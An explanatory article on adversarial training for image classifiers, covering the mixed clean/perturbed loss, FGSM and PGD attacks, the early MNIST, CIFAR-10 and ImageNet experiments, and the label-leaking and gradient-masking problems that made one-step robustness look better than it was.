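# Adversarial training on clean and perturbed inputs, and the problem of gradient masking

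## What is adversarial training on a mix of clean and perturbed inputs?

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, to resist small changes to its inputs that are designed to cause errors. At each training step, an algorithm searches for changes that make the current network err, and the network then learns to classify the changed inputs correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained on unmodified and changed inputs together, with one number setting the weight of each kind. Others had already tried such a mixture, but each changed input then required a slow numerical optimisation, which limited experiments. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, still describe adversarial training as the de facto approach to robustness. However, early experiments often overstated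 the robustness it produced. Some networks learned to infer the correct label from traces the attack left in the input (label leaking), and others developed gradients that no longer led attacks to the network's weak spots, although the weak spots remained (gradient masking).

### Classifiers, losses and perturbed inputs

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. Its output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training requires a measure of how wrong the classifier is on an example whose true label y is known. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss J(x, y), which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true class. The loss is 0.105 if that probability is 0.9 and 2.303 if it is 0.1.

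Ordinary training keeps the data fixed and lowers the loss by following its gradient with respect to the weights, which measures how the loss responds to a slight change in each weight. Backpropagation computes this gradient, and it can be carried one layer further, to the input, to compute ∇ₓJ(x, y), the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one number per pixel, which measures how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens. An attacker can use it to change the pixels in a way that raises the loss, without changing the weights.

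A clean input is an unmodified example from the dataset. An adversarial example, or perturbed input, written x', is a clean input that an attack has changed within a small limit. The term "adversarial example" covers all outputs of the attack, including those the model still classifies correctly, which is why *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) sometimes calls them "candidate" adversarial images.

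The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), limits how much an input may be changed. In most of this literature it is a max-norm budget, which means that every pixel may change at once, but none by more than ε. Some papers state ε on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 and others on a scale of 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second. A budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale is common for MNIST, a dataset of black-and-white handwritten digits. It equals about 77 levels out of 255, a change that would be visible in a photograph.

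### How the attacks work

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes one gradient and takes one step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The attacker runs the clean input through the network, computes the loss against the true label, and propagates the gradient back to the pixels. The attacker then uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, raising the pixel's value by ε if brightening it increases the loss and lowering it by ε if brightening it decreases the loss. Even pixels with small gradients move by the full ε, because the max-norm constraint limits each pixel separately, and changing one pixel less doesn't allow a larger change to another.

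For a linear model, this single step is the strongest attack the budget allows. The model computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Changing the input by δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the starting input, so the slope is the same everywhere. A change within the budget can shift the score by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of w (the sum of the absolute values of the weights). Moving every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, or against it, reaches that limit. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) derives the same bound from Hölder's inequality for any convex loss that falls as the score favors the correct class more strongly. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) also proves that FGSM solves the attacker's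 problem exactly for linear models. With n weights of average absolute value m, the largest shift is εmn, so in an image with many thousands of pixels, a change too small to see can change the score greatly.

Many deep networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient at x describes only the piece containing x. A step of length ε may cross into other pieces, where the slopes differ. FGSM maximises a linear approximation of the loss, so the point it reaches can have a much lower loss than another point within the budget, or even a lower loss than the clean input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that for small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for one step to reach nearly the same point as many steps. Their finding does not extend to large budgets. The lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues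 (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, strongly discourage relying on FGSM for attack or defence.

Kurakin and colleagues also used a one-step attack that never consults the true label. The least-likely-class attack, or "step l.l.", first asks which class the network considers least probable for the clean input, y_LL, and then moves the input toward it:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_LL))

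The sign is negative because the attacker now wants to reduce the loss for the wrong class. Like FGSM, this method requires one gradient computation, and it is useful against label leaking because it doesn't depend on the true label.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one long step with many short ones. The attacker begins at a random point within ε of the clean input and then repeats

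xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + s · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)), x − ε, x + ε)

where s is a small step size and clip pulls any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Each repetition computes a fresh gradient at the current point, so the attack can follow the loss as it bends. Kurakin and colleagues had used the same update without the random start, beginning at the clean image. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 (0 to 1 scale), and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with 7 steps of 2 within a budget of 8 (0 to 255 scale). In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the clipping does real work.

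PGD is still an approximation, since climbing from one random point may not lead to the highest loss in the box, but experiments suggest that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better. They did not rule out isolated worse points that gradients fail to reach. PGD also takes more computation than FGSM. Seven-step PGD needs seven gradient calculations per training image before each weight update, while FGSM needs one.

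All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient. A white-box attack uses the target's own parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have these, but can instead use a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on another model and then tries them on the target. This works surprisingly often because inputs that fool one network tend to fool others trained for the same task, a property that Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) list as transferability in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

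Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a specified attack with a specified budget, and it can vary considerably with the attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against white-box FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step white-box PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step white-box PGD. When the seven-step examples came from an independently trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%. This order is expected, since more steps and more knowledge of the target should help the attacker.

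### The mixed loss and one step of training

The mixed loss of Goodfellow and colleagues puts the two kinds of input into one formula:

α · J(x, y) + (1 − α) · J(x', y)

Both terms use the same label, because a change this small should not alter what the image shows. The mixing weight α is the weight on the clean term. At α = 1 the formula is ordinary training, and at α = 0 the network trains only on perturbed inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5 throughout. One training step runs as follows.

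1. Draw a small batch of clean inputs with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute an adversarial example x' for each input, using the gradients of the network as it stands.
3. Run both versions through the network and combine the two losses with weights α and 1 − α.
4. Compute the gradient of the combined loss with respect to the weights, treating x' as if it were ordinary data, and adjust the weights.
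5. Throw the adversarial examples away and start again with the next batch.

Discarding adversarial examples after use matters because the attack computes each one to exploit the network's current weights, which change as training continues. A network trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples could learn to classify those correctly but remain vulnerable to new ones.

Other authors write the mixture differently. Kurakin and colleagues replace some of the clean images in a batch with their perturbed versions, so no image appears twice. If a batch of m images has k perturbed ones, each with relative weight λ, the clean images' share of the total weight is (m − k) / (m − k + λk). They also found it important to keep both kinds of image in the same batch when the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales its internal signals by averages over the batch. *Scaling Adversarial Training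 via Data Selection* (2025) uses the adversarial loss plus λ times the clean loss, which corresponds to α = λ / (1 + λ) apart from an overall scale. It perturbs only selected images to save computation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) applies the original formula with α = 0.5 to toy models.

Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean term altogether. Their objective is to choose the weights that minimise the average, over the data, of

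max J(x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ within the budget.

Adversarial training is a min-max problem. The inner step searches for the worst perturbation, and the outer step searches for weights that do well against it. Because "no change" is one of the permitted perturbations, the worst-case loss is always at least as high as the clean loss, so reducing it also holds down the clean loss. The worst-case loss therefore already covers clean inputs, and adding a separate clean term only shifts the balance toward doing well on unmodified data.

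But that argument holds only if J(x', y) is the true maximum. In practice an attack supplies x', and if the attack is poor, J(x', y) may be far below the worst-case loss, or even below the clean loss. A low J(x', y) then doesn't guarantee a low loss on other perturbations. With FGSM in the second term, the mixed loss is best understood as an objective that approximates robustness when the attack is good. The clean term helps keep the clean loss low, which an exact maximum would do without it.

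A similar condition applies to treating x' as fixed data in the weight update. The adversarial example depends on the weights, but Goodfellow and colleagues noted that with FGSM the update cannot account for how it will move, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that ignoring this dependence loses nothing if the function is smooth and x' is the exact maximiser. Neither condition strictly holds for deep networks, but Mądry and colleagues justify the approach by observing that the adversarial loss still falls steadily in training.

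### A worked example in logistic regression

Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, is simple enough that the whole calculation can be done by hand. The label y is 1 or −1, and the model gives the class y = 1 the probability 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)). The margin M = y(w·x + b) is positive when the model is right and increases with the probability the model gives the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is softplus(−M), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ).

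The gradient of this loss with respect to x is a positive number times −y·w. FGSM therefore gives x' = x − ε·y·sign(w). Putting x' into the margin yields

y(w·x' + b) = M − ε·y²·‖w‖₁ = M − ε‖w‖₁

because y² = 1 for either label. The worst-case loss is softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)), in agreement with the formulas of Feng and Paudice and of Ribeiro and colleagues. The version printed in 2014 has y multiplying the ε‖w‖₁ term as well. That is harmless for y = 1, but for y = −1 it makes the attack lower the loss.

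Suppose a model has 100 weights, each of size 0.1, so that ‖w‖₁ = 10, and the attack has a budget of 0.1, the most it can change each coordinate of the input, in the input's own units. An input with a margin of 2 has a clean loss of softplus(−2) = 0.127. The attack can reduce the margin by 0.1 × 10 = 1, which gives an adversarial loss of softplus(−1) = 0.313. At α = 0.5 the mixed loss is 0.220. The model still classifies the perturbed input correctly, but the probability of the true class drops from 88% to 73%, and a budget above 0.2 would let the attack change the classification. Moving each coordinate up or down by 0.1 at random would typically shift the margin by about 0.1, a tenth of what the attack achieves.

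The clean and adversarial terms can influence learning unequally even when they have equal weight in the loss. The weight update multiplies each input by the gradient of softplus, which is 0.119 for the clean input and 0.269 for the perturbed one. At α = 0.5, the adversarial term therefore supplies roughly 69% of the update on this example, because the model assigns the correct class a lower probability when the input is perturbed.

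The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles L1 regularisation, a familiar penalty on large weights, but it sits inside the softplus, so its effect shrinks as the margin grows, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. With the same weights, the attack adds 0.186 to the loss at a margin of 2 but only 0.004 at a margin of 6, whereas an ordinary penalty would add the same amount at both. Even so, adversarial training does not end up with the same classifier as ordinary training. Feng and Paudice proved that when some straight boundary separates the two classes with all permitted perturbations included, gradient descent on the pure worst-case loss turns toward the boundary with the widest margin around the perturbed data. This boundary can have a different orientation from the one ordinary training turns toward, which has the widest margin around the clean data.

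## What did the first experiments find, and how did they set the mixing weight?

Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial example" in 2013, also trained networks on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. Their attack searched for the smallest change r that makes a network classify the image x + r differently from x. It used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that has to evaluate the network and its gradient many times for each image, and training on the results meant repeating the search throughout the run. Goodfellow and colleagues later wrote that the mixture regularised the network somewhat, but that nobody had shown it could beat dropout (a standard technique that switches off random units during training) on a leading benchmark, partly because the attack was so slow. Studying how much of each kind of image the mixture should contain would also have taken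 a lot of computation.

### An untuned half-and-half mixture on MNIST

FGSM removed most of that computation, but Goodfellow and colleagues still didn't tune the mixing weight, α. They wrote that their initial guess of 0.5 worked well enough to keep. Their main test was on MNIST, with a budget of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale and a maxout network trained with dropout. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs.

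At first, adversarial training lowered the error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so the number of mistakes fell from 94 to 84. Counts of that size vary by about ten through chance, so this drop is weak evidence on its own.

Goodfellow and colleagues also noticed that the network still made mistakes on adversarial versions of its own training images, so they enlarged it from 240 units per layer to 1,600. They changed the stopping rule too. Training usually stops when the error on a held-out set of clean images no longer falls. With adversarial training that error went almost flat, while the error on adversarial versions of the held-out images did not, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop. They then retrained on all 60,000 training images with five random seeds. Four runs reached a clean test error of 0.77% and one reached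 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%.

Without adversarial training, the large network overfitted and had an error of 1.14%. It made 114 mistakes, compared with about 78 with adversarial training. This gap is more convincing than the original gap of ten, although the stopping rule may account for some of it. The adversarially trained network's error of 0.782% was the best published result for networks that receive no information about how the pixels are arranged, but it was statistically tied with an earlier result of 0.79% from a different kind of pre-training combined with dropout.

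The effect on attacked images was much larger. Adversarial training cut this kind of network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the adversarially trained network did make a mistake, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested each network on adversarial examples computed on the other. Examples computed on the adversarially trained network fooled the undefended one 40.9% of the time, while examples computed on the undefended network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time. They took this difference as a sign that the adversarially trained network was more robust. But 19.6% is also higher than that network's 17.9% error rate on examples computed with its own gradients. An attacker without access to those gradients did slightly more damage than one with access, the reverse of what one would expect. The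 gap is only 170 images in 10,000 and is easy to overlook in a paper focused mainly on clean test error. The same reversal later appeared on a much larger scale and became one of the main signs of gradient masking.

### Why the mixture looked like a regulariser

A regulariser is anything added to training that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely, so that it does better on new data. Goodfellow and colleagues presented adversarial training mainly in these terms, and a small rearrangement of the mixed loss makes it clear why:

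α · J(x, y) + (1 − α) · J(x', y) = J(x, y) + (1 − α) · [J(x', y) − J(x, y)]

The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how much the attack raises the loss, weighted by the adversarial share, 1 − α. For a small budget, FGSM raises the loss by about ε times the L1 norm of the input gradient, so the penalty is roughly (1 − α) · ε · ‖∇ₓJ‖₁. In this approximation the mixing weight and the budget matter only through their product, so changing one can offset a poor choice of the other. This may partly explain why an untuned α did no visible harm to clean error. The approximation gets worse as ε grows, and it doesn't predict robustness at a particular budget, because a heavy penalty computed at a tiny ε may not protect against an attacker who uses a large one.

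To test whether any disturbance of the inputs would have the same effect as the attack, Goodfellow and colleagues trained control networks on random noise of the same size. Adding or subtracting ε at random on each pixel gave an error of 86.2% on FGSM examples, and drawing each pixel's noise uniformly between −ε and ε gave 90.4%. Neither is much different from the 89.4% of a network with no defence. In many dimensions random noise is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so its contributions to the loss mostly cancel, and sometimes it lowers the loss. They described adversarial training as a way of selecting the noisy versions of an image that are hardest for the network to classify.

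They also tried an L1 penalty on the first layer's weights, which the algebra of logistic regression suggests is similar to adversarial training. With a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller than the ε that worked well for adversarial training, the network was already stuck at over 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients allowed it to learn but didn't improve its results on test data. A weight penalty penalizes the network for damage that an attacker usually couldn't do.

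Szegedy and colleagues had reported that perturbing the hidden layers regularised best, in a network whose hidden units had bounded outputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on networks with unbounded hidden units, the networks learned to make their hidden values very large, so that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. This lowered the adversarial part of the loss without making the classifier any harder to fool at the input. Goodfellow and colleagues went back to perturbing the input, where the network can't change the scale. The same incentive to lower the loss without becoming more robust was behind the less crude tricks later found in image classifiers.

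### Training without the clean half

If adversarial training is a regulariser, there is no obvious reason to keep α at one half, and within a year two groups had set it to zero. Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, computed an FGSM example for each training image and updated the weights on that example alone. The budget ε alone then sets the strength of the regularisation, and at ε = 0 the method becomes ordinary training.

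On MNIST, with a budget of 0.08 and no dropout, the best of these networks had a clean test error of 0.78%, compared with 1.40% in earlier published work that used similar units and ordinary training. Their error on the clean training images fell to zero, although they trained only on perturbed images. Nøkland concluded that adversarial examples could replace clean ones on this dataset. His explanation was that an update that puts the perturbed image on the right side of the boundary between two classes also pushes the boundary away from the clean image. Repeating this widens the margin in whichever direction it is currently narrowest.

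The results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent. For a convolutional network, adversarial training reduced clean error from 14.5% to 13.6% with one method of preparing the images and raised it from 15.7% to 17.1% with another. The robustness test was also mild. Nøkland computed the adversarial examples on a separate undefended network, and at a budget of 0.25 these raised the error of another ordinary network only to 22%. Adversarial training reduced that to 4%. He reported no white-box attack on the adversarially trained network, so the paper's evidence about defence is rather weak, though its evidence about regularisation is good.

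In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) aimed mainly for robustness. They considered both the mixed loss and Nøkland's version heuristic, since neither had an argument that the resulting classifier would be robust. They proposed instead to minimise the worst-case loss over all perturbations within a budget, the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues made standard two years later, and approximated the worst case with a single gradient. Every image in their training batches was perturbed. They also compared their method with the mixed loss, using an L2 budget, which limits the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) rather than the change to each pixel.

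| Dataset and network | L2 budget | Clean accuracy, mixed loss | Clean accuracy, all adversarial | Accuracy under attack, mixed loss | Accuracy under attack, all adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 1.5 | 99.1% | 99.0% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.5 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 90.7% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.5 | 85.6% | 86.4% | 74.5% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-10, with batch normalisation | 0.5 | 88.6% | 89.0% | 77.5% | 78.5% |

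Dropping the clean term barely reduced clean accuracy on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the all-adversarial networks did slightly better on clean images than the mixed ones. (Dropout without adversarial training still had the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 88.1% without batch normalisation.) Accuracy under attack rose in every case. But the comparison changed both α and the type of perturbation, so it doesn't establish that zero is the right value for α. Huang and colleagues trained and tested their networks on L2 perturbations, whereas the published method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the sign step. Some of the advantage probably comes from training on the same kind of perturbation as the test.

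There is also some reason to doubt the attacks, because all of them relied on a single linear approximation of the network. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network with neither dropout nor adversarial training had 42.0% accuracy under the L2 attack. Adding batch normalisation, which is unrelated to security, raised this to 74.7%, within four points of the best adversarially trained network in the table. On a fixed set of adversarial examples computed on another network, the same change raised accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 76.9% to 79.3%. If batch normalisation had made the network so much harder to fool, accuracy on the fixed set should have risen more too. It more likely made the L2 attack less effective.

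### Taking the mixture to ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues took adversarial training from these small datasets to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using a large convolutional network called Inception v3. They wanted to control the number of adversarial examples in a batch separately from the importance of each one, so they used the loss

[Σ J(x, y) over clean images + λ · Σ J(x', y) over perturbed images] / [(m − k) + λk]

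with m images in the batch, k of them perturbed, and λ as the relative weight of a perturbed image. The denominator turns the sum into a weighted average, so changing k or λ doesn't change the overall scale of the loss.

At each step they drew 32 images, replaced the first 16 with adversarial versions computed using the network's current weights, and updated the weights once on the resulting batch. They set λ, the weight of each adversarial image's loss relative to a clean image's, to 0.3. The 16 clean images then have a combined weight of 16 and the 16 adversarial images a combined weight of 4.8, so the adversarial share is 4.8/20.8, or 23%. In the notation of the mixed loss, α is about 0.77.

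The weighting is easy to misread because half the images in each batch were adversarial. Taking this to mean α = 0.5 would give adversarial examples more than twice the weight they had on ImageNet. *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2018), for example, describes the recipe as replacing half the clean examples in each batch, which is correct but leaves out λ. Its own loss weights the clean and adversarial parts equally, as in 2014, and adds a term that pulls together the network's outputs for the two kinds of image.

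Kurakin and colleagues trained only on clean images for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 steps, mostly so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained network. Delaying adversarial training by up to 40,000 steps made almost no difference to final accuracy on clean images but reduced accuracy under large perturbations by up to four points.

A shared batch probably mattered because batch normalisation works differently in training and testing. In training it uses the averages of the current batch, but at test time it uses stored averages from training. If clean and perturbed images were in separate batches, the network would adapt to different averages for each kind, then have to handle both at test time with a single stored set that fits neither.

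Later work disagreed about this remedy. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) argued that clean and perturbed images produce such different statistics that a shared estimate of them weakens robustness, and recommended normalising each kind separately or using a form of normalisation that doesn't depend on the batch. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) used the same separation to get higher accuracy on ordinary images. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) then traced part of the evidence for this view to a flaw in the earlier comparison, and found a smaller gap between the two kinds of image once the flaw was fixed. In either case, the number of adversarial images in a shared batch affects both their weight in the loss and the averages used to normalise every image in the batch.

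The ImageNet recipe also varied the budget, ε. With a fixed ε, Kurakin and colleagues found that networks became robust only to that value, so a network trained at 16 (on the 0 to 255 scale) could remain vulnerable to smaller changes. This would make sense if the network had learned to handle only the particular points that the attack produces. A network that gave the right answer everywhere in the larger box would also be right everywhere in a smaller one, which lies inside it. Song and colleagues similarly note that FGSM examples always lie on the edge of the box. The ImageNet recipe therefore drew ε afresh for each image from a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 8, ignoring the sign and cutting it off at 16. The average budget is then about 5.8, and more than two thirds of the training examples have a budget below 8.

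### How much of the batch to perturb

Kurakin and colleagues compared different proportions of clean and adversarial images, which nobody had done in 2014. They kept the batch at 32 images and varied k, using the one-step least-likely-class attack for both training and testing. The adversarial shares below are calculated from the loss formula, assuming λ stayed at 0.3 throughout, and don't appear in their paper.

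| Perturbed images in a batch of 32 (k) | Implied adversarial share | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the one-step attack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Most of the gain in accuracy under attack came from the first few perturbed images. With only four in the batch, carrying about 4% of the weight, accuracy under attack more than doubled, with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. Going from 4 to 16 added nearly ten points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Going from 16 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points and barely changed accuracy under attack. Kurakin and colleagues therefore settled on 16, half the batch, which they called a reasonable trade-off.

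The small differences in the flat part of the right-hand column are probably noise. The paper's main experiment also used k = 16 and the same attack, but accuracy at ε = 16 was 73.9% instead of 75.4%. The results for k = 16, 24 and 32 differ by less than that 1.5-point gap, so they give no good reason to think that 24 is better than 16 or 32. The fall in clean accuracy is steadier and more believable, but the sweep can't separate its possible causes. As k rises, the adversarial loss gets more weight, the network trains on fewer clean images, and the normalisation averages move toward those of perturbed images. At k = 32, the network is tested on clean images though it has seen none since the clean-only opening phase, and its stored averages come from perturbed images. Part of the last drop in clean accuracy may therefore have causes other than the mixing weight.

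The result also differs from that of Huang and colleagues, who found that all-adversarial batches did no harm. Kurakin and colleagues attributed the difference to dataset size. A network that overfits a small dataset benefits from a regulariser. Large ImageNet models of the time still made many errors on their training data, so a regulariser could raise the training error by more than it narrowed the gap between training and test error. They therefore recommended adversarial training when a model is overfitting or when security matters. On ImageNet, only the security reason applied, and choosing the mixing weight meant deciding how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

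Choosing k requires a good measure of robustness, and this is the sweep's weakest point. The networks were tested against the same single-step attack used to train them. A value of k that gives a good trade-off against this attack could give a poor one against a stronger attack, and later work with stronger attacks had to revisit the choice of k.

### Strong results against one step, almost none against many

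In the main ImageNet experiment, accuracy under the one-step least-likely-class attack rose from 29.5% to 73.9% at ε = 16, and it was between 73.5% and 74.5% at smaller values of ε. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, so the network was nearly as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues had chosen this attack after comparing several one-step methods. FGSM was a poor choice for training because the resulting network scored higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, for reasons that had little to do with robustness. Training on random noise worked no better on ImageNet than on MNIST, and the resulting networks did slightly worse under FGSM than a network with no defence.

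A second set of tests in the same paper uses attacks that take many small steps. At a budget of 16, these attacks took 20 steps, each changing pixels by one level out of 255. The iterative least-likely-class attack moves toward an unlikely class like its one-step version, but recomputes the gradient after each step. The basic iterative method is PGD without the random start.

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
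|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely-class | 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 2 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The 73.9% and the 1.5% come from the same training recipe, with the same budget and the same kind of target class, but the attacks differ in how many gradients they compute. Under the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at both budgets. Almost all of the apparent robustness disappeared once the attacker took smaller steps and recomputed the gradient, and even a budget of 2, invisible in most photographs, reduced accuracy to about 30%. Kurakin and colleagues reported this and concluded that one-step training confers no robustness to iterative attacks. They could not yet explain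 why the difference was so extreme. The explanation, gradient masking, came the following year.

They did find it reassuring that iterative examples transferred poorly between networks. At ε = 16, about half of the FGSM examples that fooled the network they were made for also fooled another network, compared with 9% to 15% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. An attacker without access to the target would therefore have to rely on one-step examples, which adversarial training seemed to handle. This argument is reasonable, but the transfer tests used ordinarily trained networks as both source and target, so they don't show how well an adversarially trained network would resist examples made on another network. The small reversal on MNIST was already a reason to check.

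With k = 16, the network had practically no robustness to the iterative least-likely-class attack at the larger budgets, so it was not trading clean accuracy for that kind of protection. Kurakin and colleagues had found a sensible setting for resisting a one-step attack, but they could not tell from their sweep over k whether an adversarial weight of 23% was too high or too low for real robustness.

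Their experiments suggested that larger networks benefit more from adversarial training. They multiplied the number of filters in every layer of Inception v3 by a factor between 0.5 and 2, trained each version with and without adversarial examples, and divided accuracy on attacked images by accuracy on clean ones. With ordinary training, this ratio peaked at an intermediate size, but with adversarial training it kept rising as the network grew and came close to 1 for one-step attacks at double width. Adding two more blocks of layers also helped, reducing the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training from 0.8 points to 0.6 and slightly raising accuracy under the one-step attack at every perturbation size. The larger network had also gained the most on MNIST.

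Under iterative attacks, the ratio also tended to rise with network size, with some exceptions, but it stayed far from 1 for every network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried including iterative examples in the training batches. This took a lot of computation, significantly lowered clean accuracy, and still didn't make the network robust. They thought much larger models might be necessary.

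## Why did some models score higher on attacked images than on clean ones?

Kurakin and colleagues avoided FGSM in their main ImageNet experiment partly because it had given a suspiciously good result. They had trained and tested one network with FGSM and another with the least-likely-class attack, using perturbation budgets measured on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Attack used for training and testing | Clean accuracy | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
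|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-likely-class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |

The FGSM network did better on attacked images than on clean ones at every perturbation size, by as much as 12.1 points. With 50,000 test images, a gap that large can't be due to chance. It can't be due to robustness either, because a worst-case attack could always leave the image unchanged, so accuracy under it can't exceed clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that FGSM had put traces of the true label into the images and that the network had learned to recognise them, which they called label leaking.

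### The definition, and a leak nobody had noticed

Kurakin and colleagues say an image's label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. Accuracy on attacked images exceeds clean accuracy only when there are enough leaks to outweigh the errors the attack causes.

An obvious comparison is with FGSM computed from the class the network predicts instead of the true class. When the network classifies the clean image correctly, the two classes are the same, so both attacks produce the same example. By this comparison, leaks can occur only on clean images that the network gets wrong. The FGSM network got 23.4% of clean images wrong, and at ε = 8 the true-class attack must have turned at least half of those mistakes into correct answers.

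Kurakin and colleagues also found label leaking in the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained two years earlier. It peaked at 79 leaks in 10,000 test images, at a budget of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leaks corrected, so the network made more mistakes on attacked digits than on clean ones at every budget listed, from 0.05 to 0.5. ImageNet also left more room for accuracy to rise under attack, because the model there misclassified nearly a quarter of clean images, compared with under 1% for the MNIST model.

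### How the gradient carries the label

A linear softmax model shows where the trace comes from. It gives each class k a score wₖ·x + bₖ, then turns the scores into probabilities pₖ by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p_y, and its gradient with respect to the input is

∇ₓJ(x, y) = Σₖ (pₖ − 1[k = y]) · wₖ = Σₖ pₖwₖ − w_y

where 1[k = y] is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The sum Σₖ pₖwₖ depends only on the image and the model. The last term, −w_y, depends on the true label, and it is there whatever the image looks like.

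With two classes, cat and dog, the gradient is p_dog · (w_dog − w_cat) if the label is "cat" and p_cat · (w_cat − w_dog) if it is "dog". FGSM keeps only the signs, so the probabilities don't affect the result. Every cat picture receives the pattern ε · sign(w_dog − w_cat), and every dog picture receives its negative. A second classifier could sort the pictures perfectly by the added pattern alone. With more classes, the pattern also varies with the probabilities, so it indicates the label less clearly, but the label still affects it.

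If the attack uses the model's own prediction in place of the true label y, the perturbation depends only on the model and the image, so it adds no information about the true label. It may still make information already in the image easier to use.

The linear model can't exploit the pattern it creates, because its loss is convex in x and a step along the sign of the gradient always raises the loss. For a network to benefit, a faint version of the pattern must lower the probability of the true class, since the gradient measures the effect of a small change, while the full-strength pattern must raise it. A deep network's loss can curve this way, and one-step training encourages this because the training examples contain the pattern at full strength. Kurakin and colleagues thought the leak occurred because a one-step attack makes a simple, predictable change. They found that it vanished with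 multi-step attacks, presumably because their output is more varied.

The blog post *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training* tested whether the signs of the loss gradients alone are enough to recover the label. It computed the gradients of an untrained three-layer network on MNIST, kept only their signs, and trained a linear classifier to predict the digit from them. The post reports a 96% validation "error", but must mean accuracy, since it treats the figure as confirmation. In a network with several layers, the gradient also depends on which units the image activates. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from the image rather than the label used to compute the loss, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks.

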